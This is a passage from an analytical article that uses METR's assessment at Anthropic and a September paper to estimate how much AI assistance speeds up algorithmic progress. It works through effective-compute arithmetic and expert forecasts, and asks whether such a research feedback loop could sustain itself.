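The September paper had to infer the effect of AI from surveys, whereas METR's assessment measured the result. In one respect that result is more striking than a doubling, because better algorithms, training methods and data must account for the whole increase. Training compute also raises the index, but METR found that it was not growing any faster than before.

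Suppose, using the paper's figures, that efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, so effective computing power grew 13.5-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective computing power would have to grow about 140-fold a year (13.5^1.9). If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold. In logarithmic terms, algorithmic progress would then be about three times as fast as before, rather than about twice as fast.

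A 31-fold annual improvement is hard to believe, which is reason to suspect that the index overstates the acceleration, perhaps because of training on checkable tasks. At the bottom of METR's range, where the index rises only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives a 6.5-fold annual improvement in efficiency, which would still be a large change from threefold.

In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8 per cent. METR's own later central estimate of the acceleration is well short of a tripling, though the top of its range is not.

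A doubled rate is still compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Suppose that AI assistance suddenly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and then stops getting better, while staff and computing power continue to grow as before. The faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace then falls. If β = 0.5 and efficiency previously tripled each year, the pace drops to 1.5 times the old rate after nine months and to 1.25 times after 20 months. Someone who measured it only in the first few months would find a doubling, as they might if the loop were about to run away.

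AI assistance at Anthropic has continued to improve, so progress there need not slow in this way. But leading AI companies have also been rapidly adding staff and computing power. If a loop needs these increases to keep accelerating, it is not self-sustaining in the paper's sense, although progress would look just as fast from outside the company while the increases continued.

METR's finding should therefore raise estimates of how much AI contributes to research, and it makes the lowest rows of the table harder to defend. It doesn't show how much research effort each further point of capability adds. To make that estimate possible, the September paper asks AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw data on several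 of these at Anthropic, including efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but the public version omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative.
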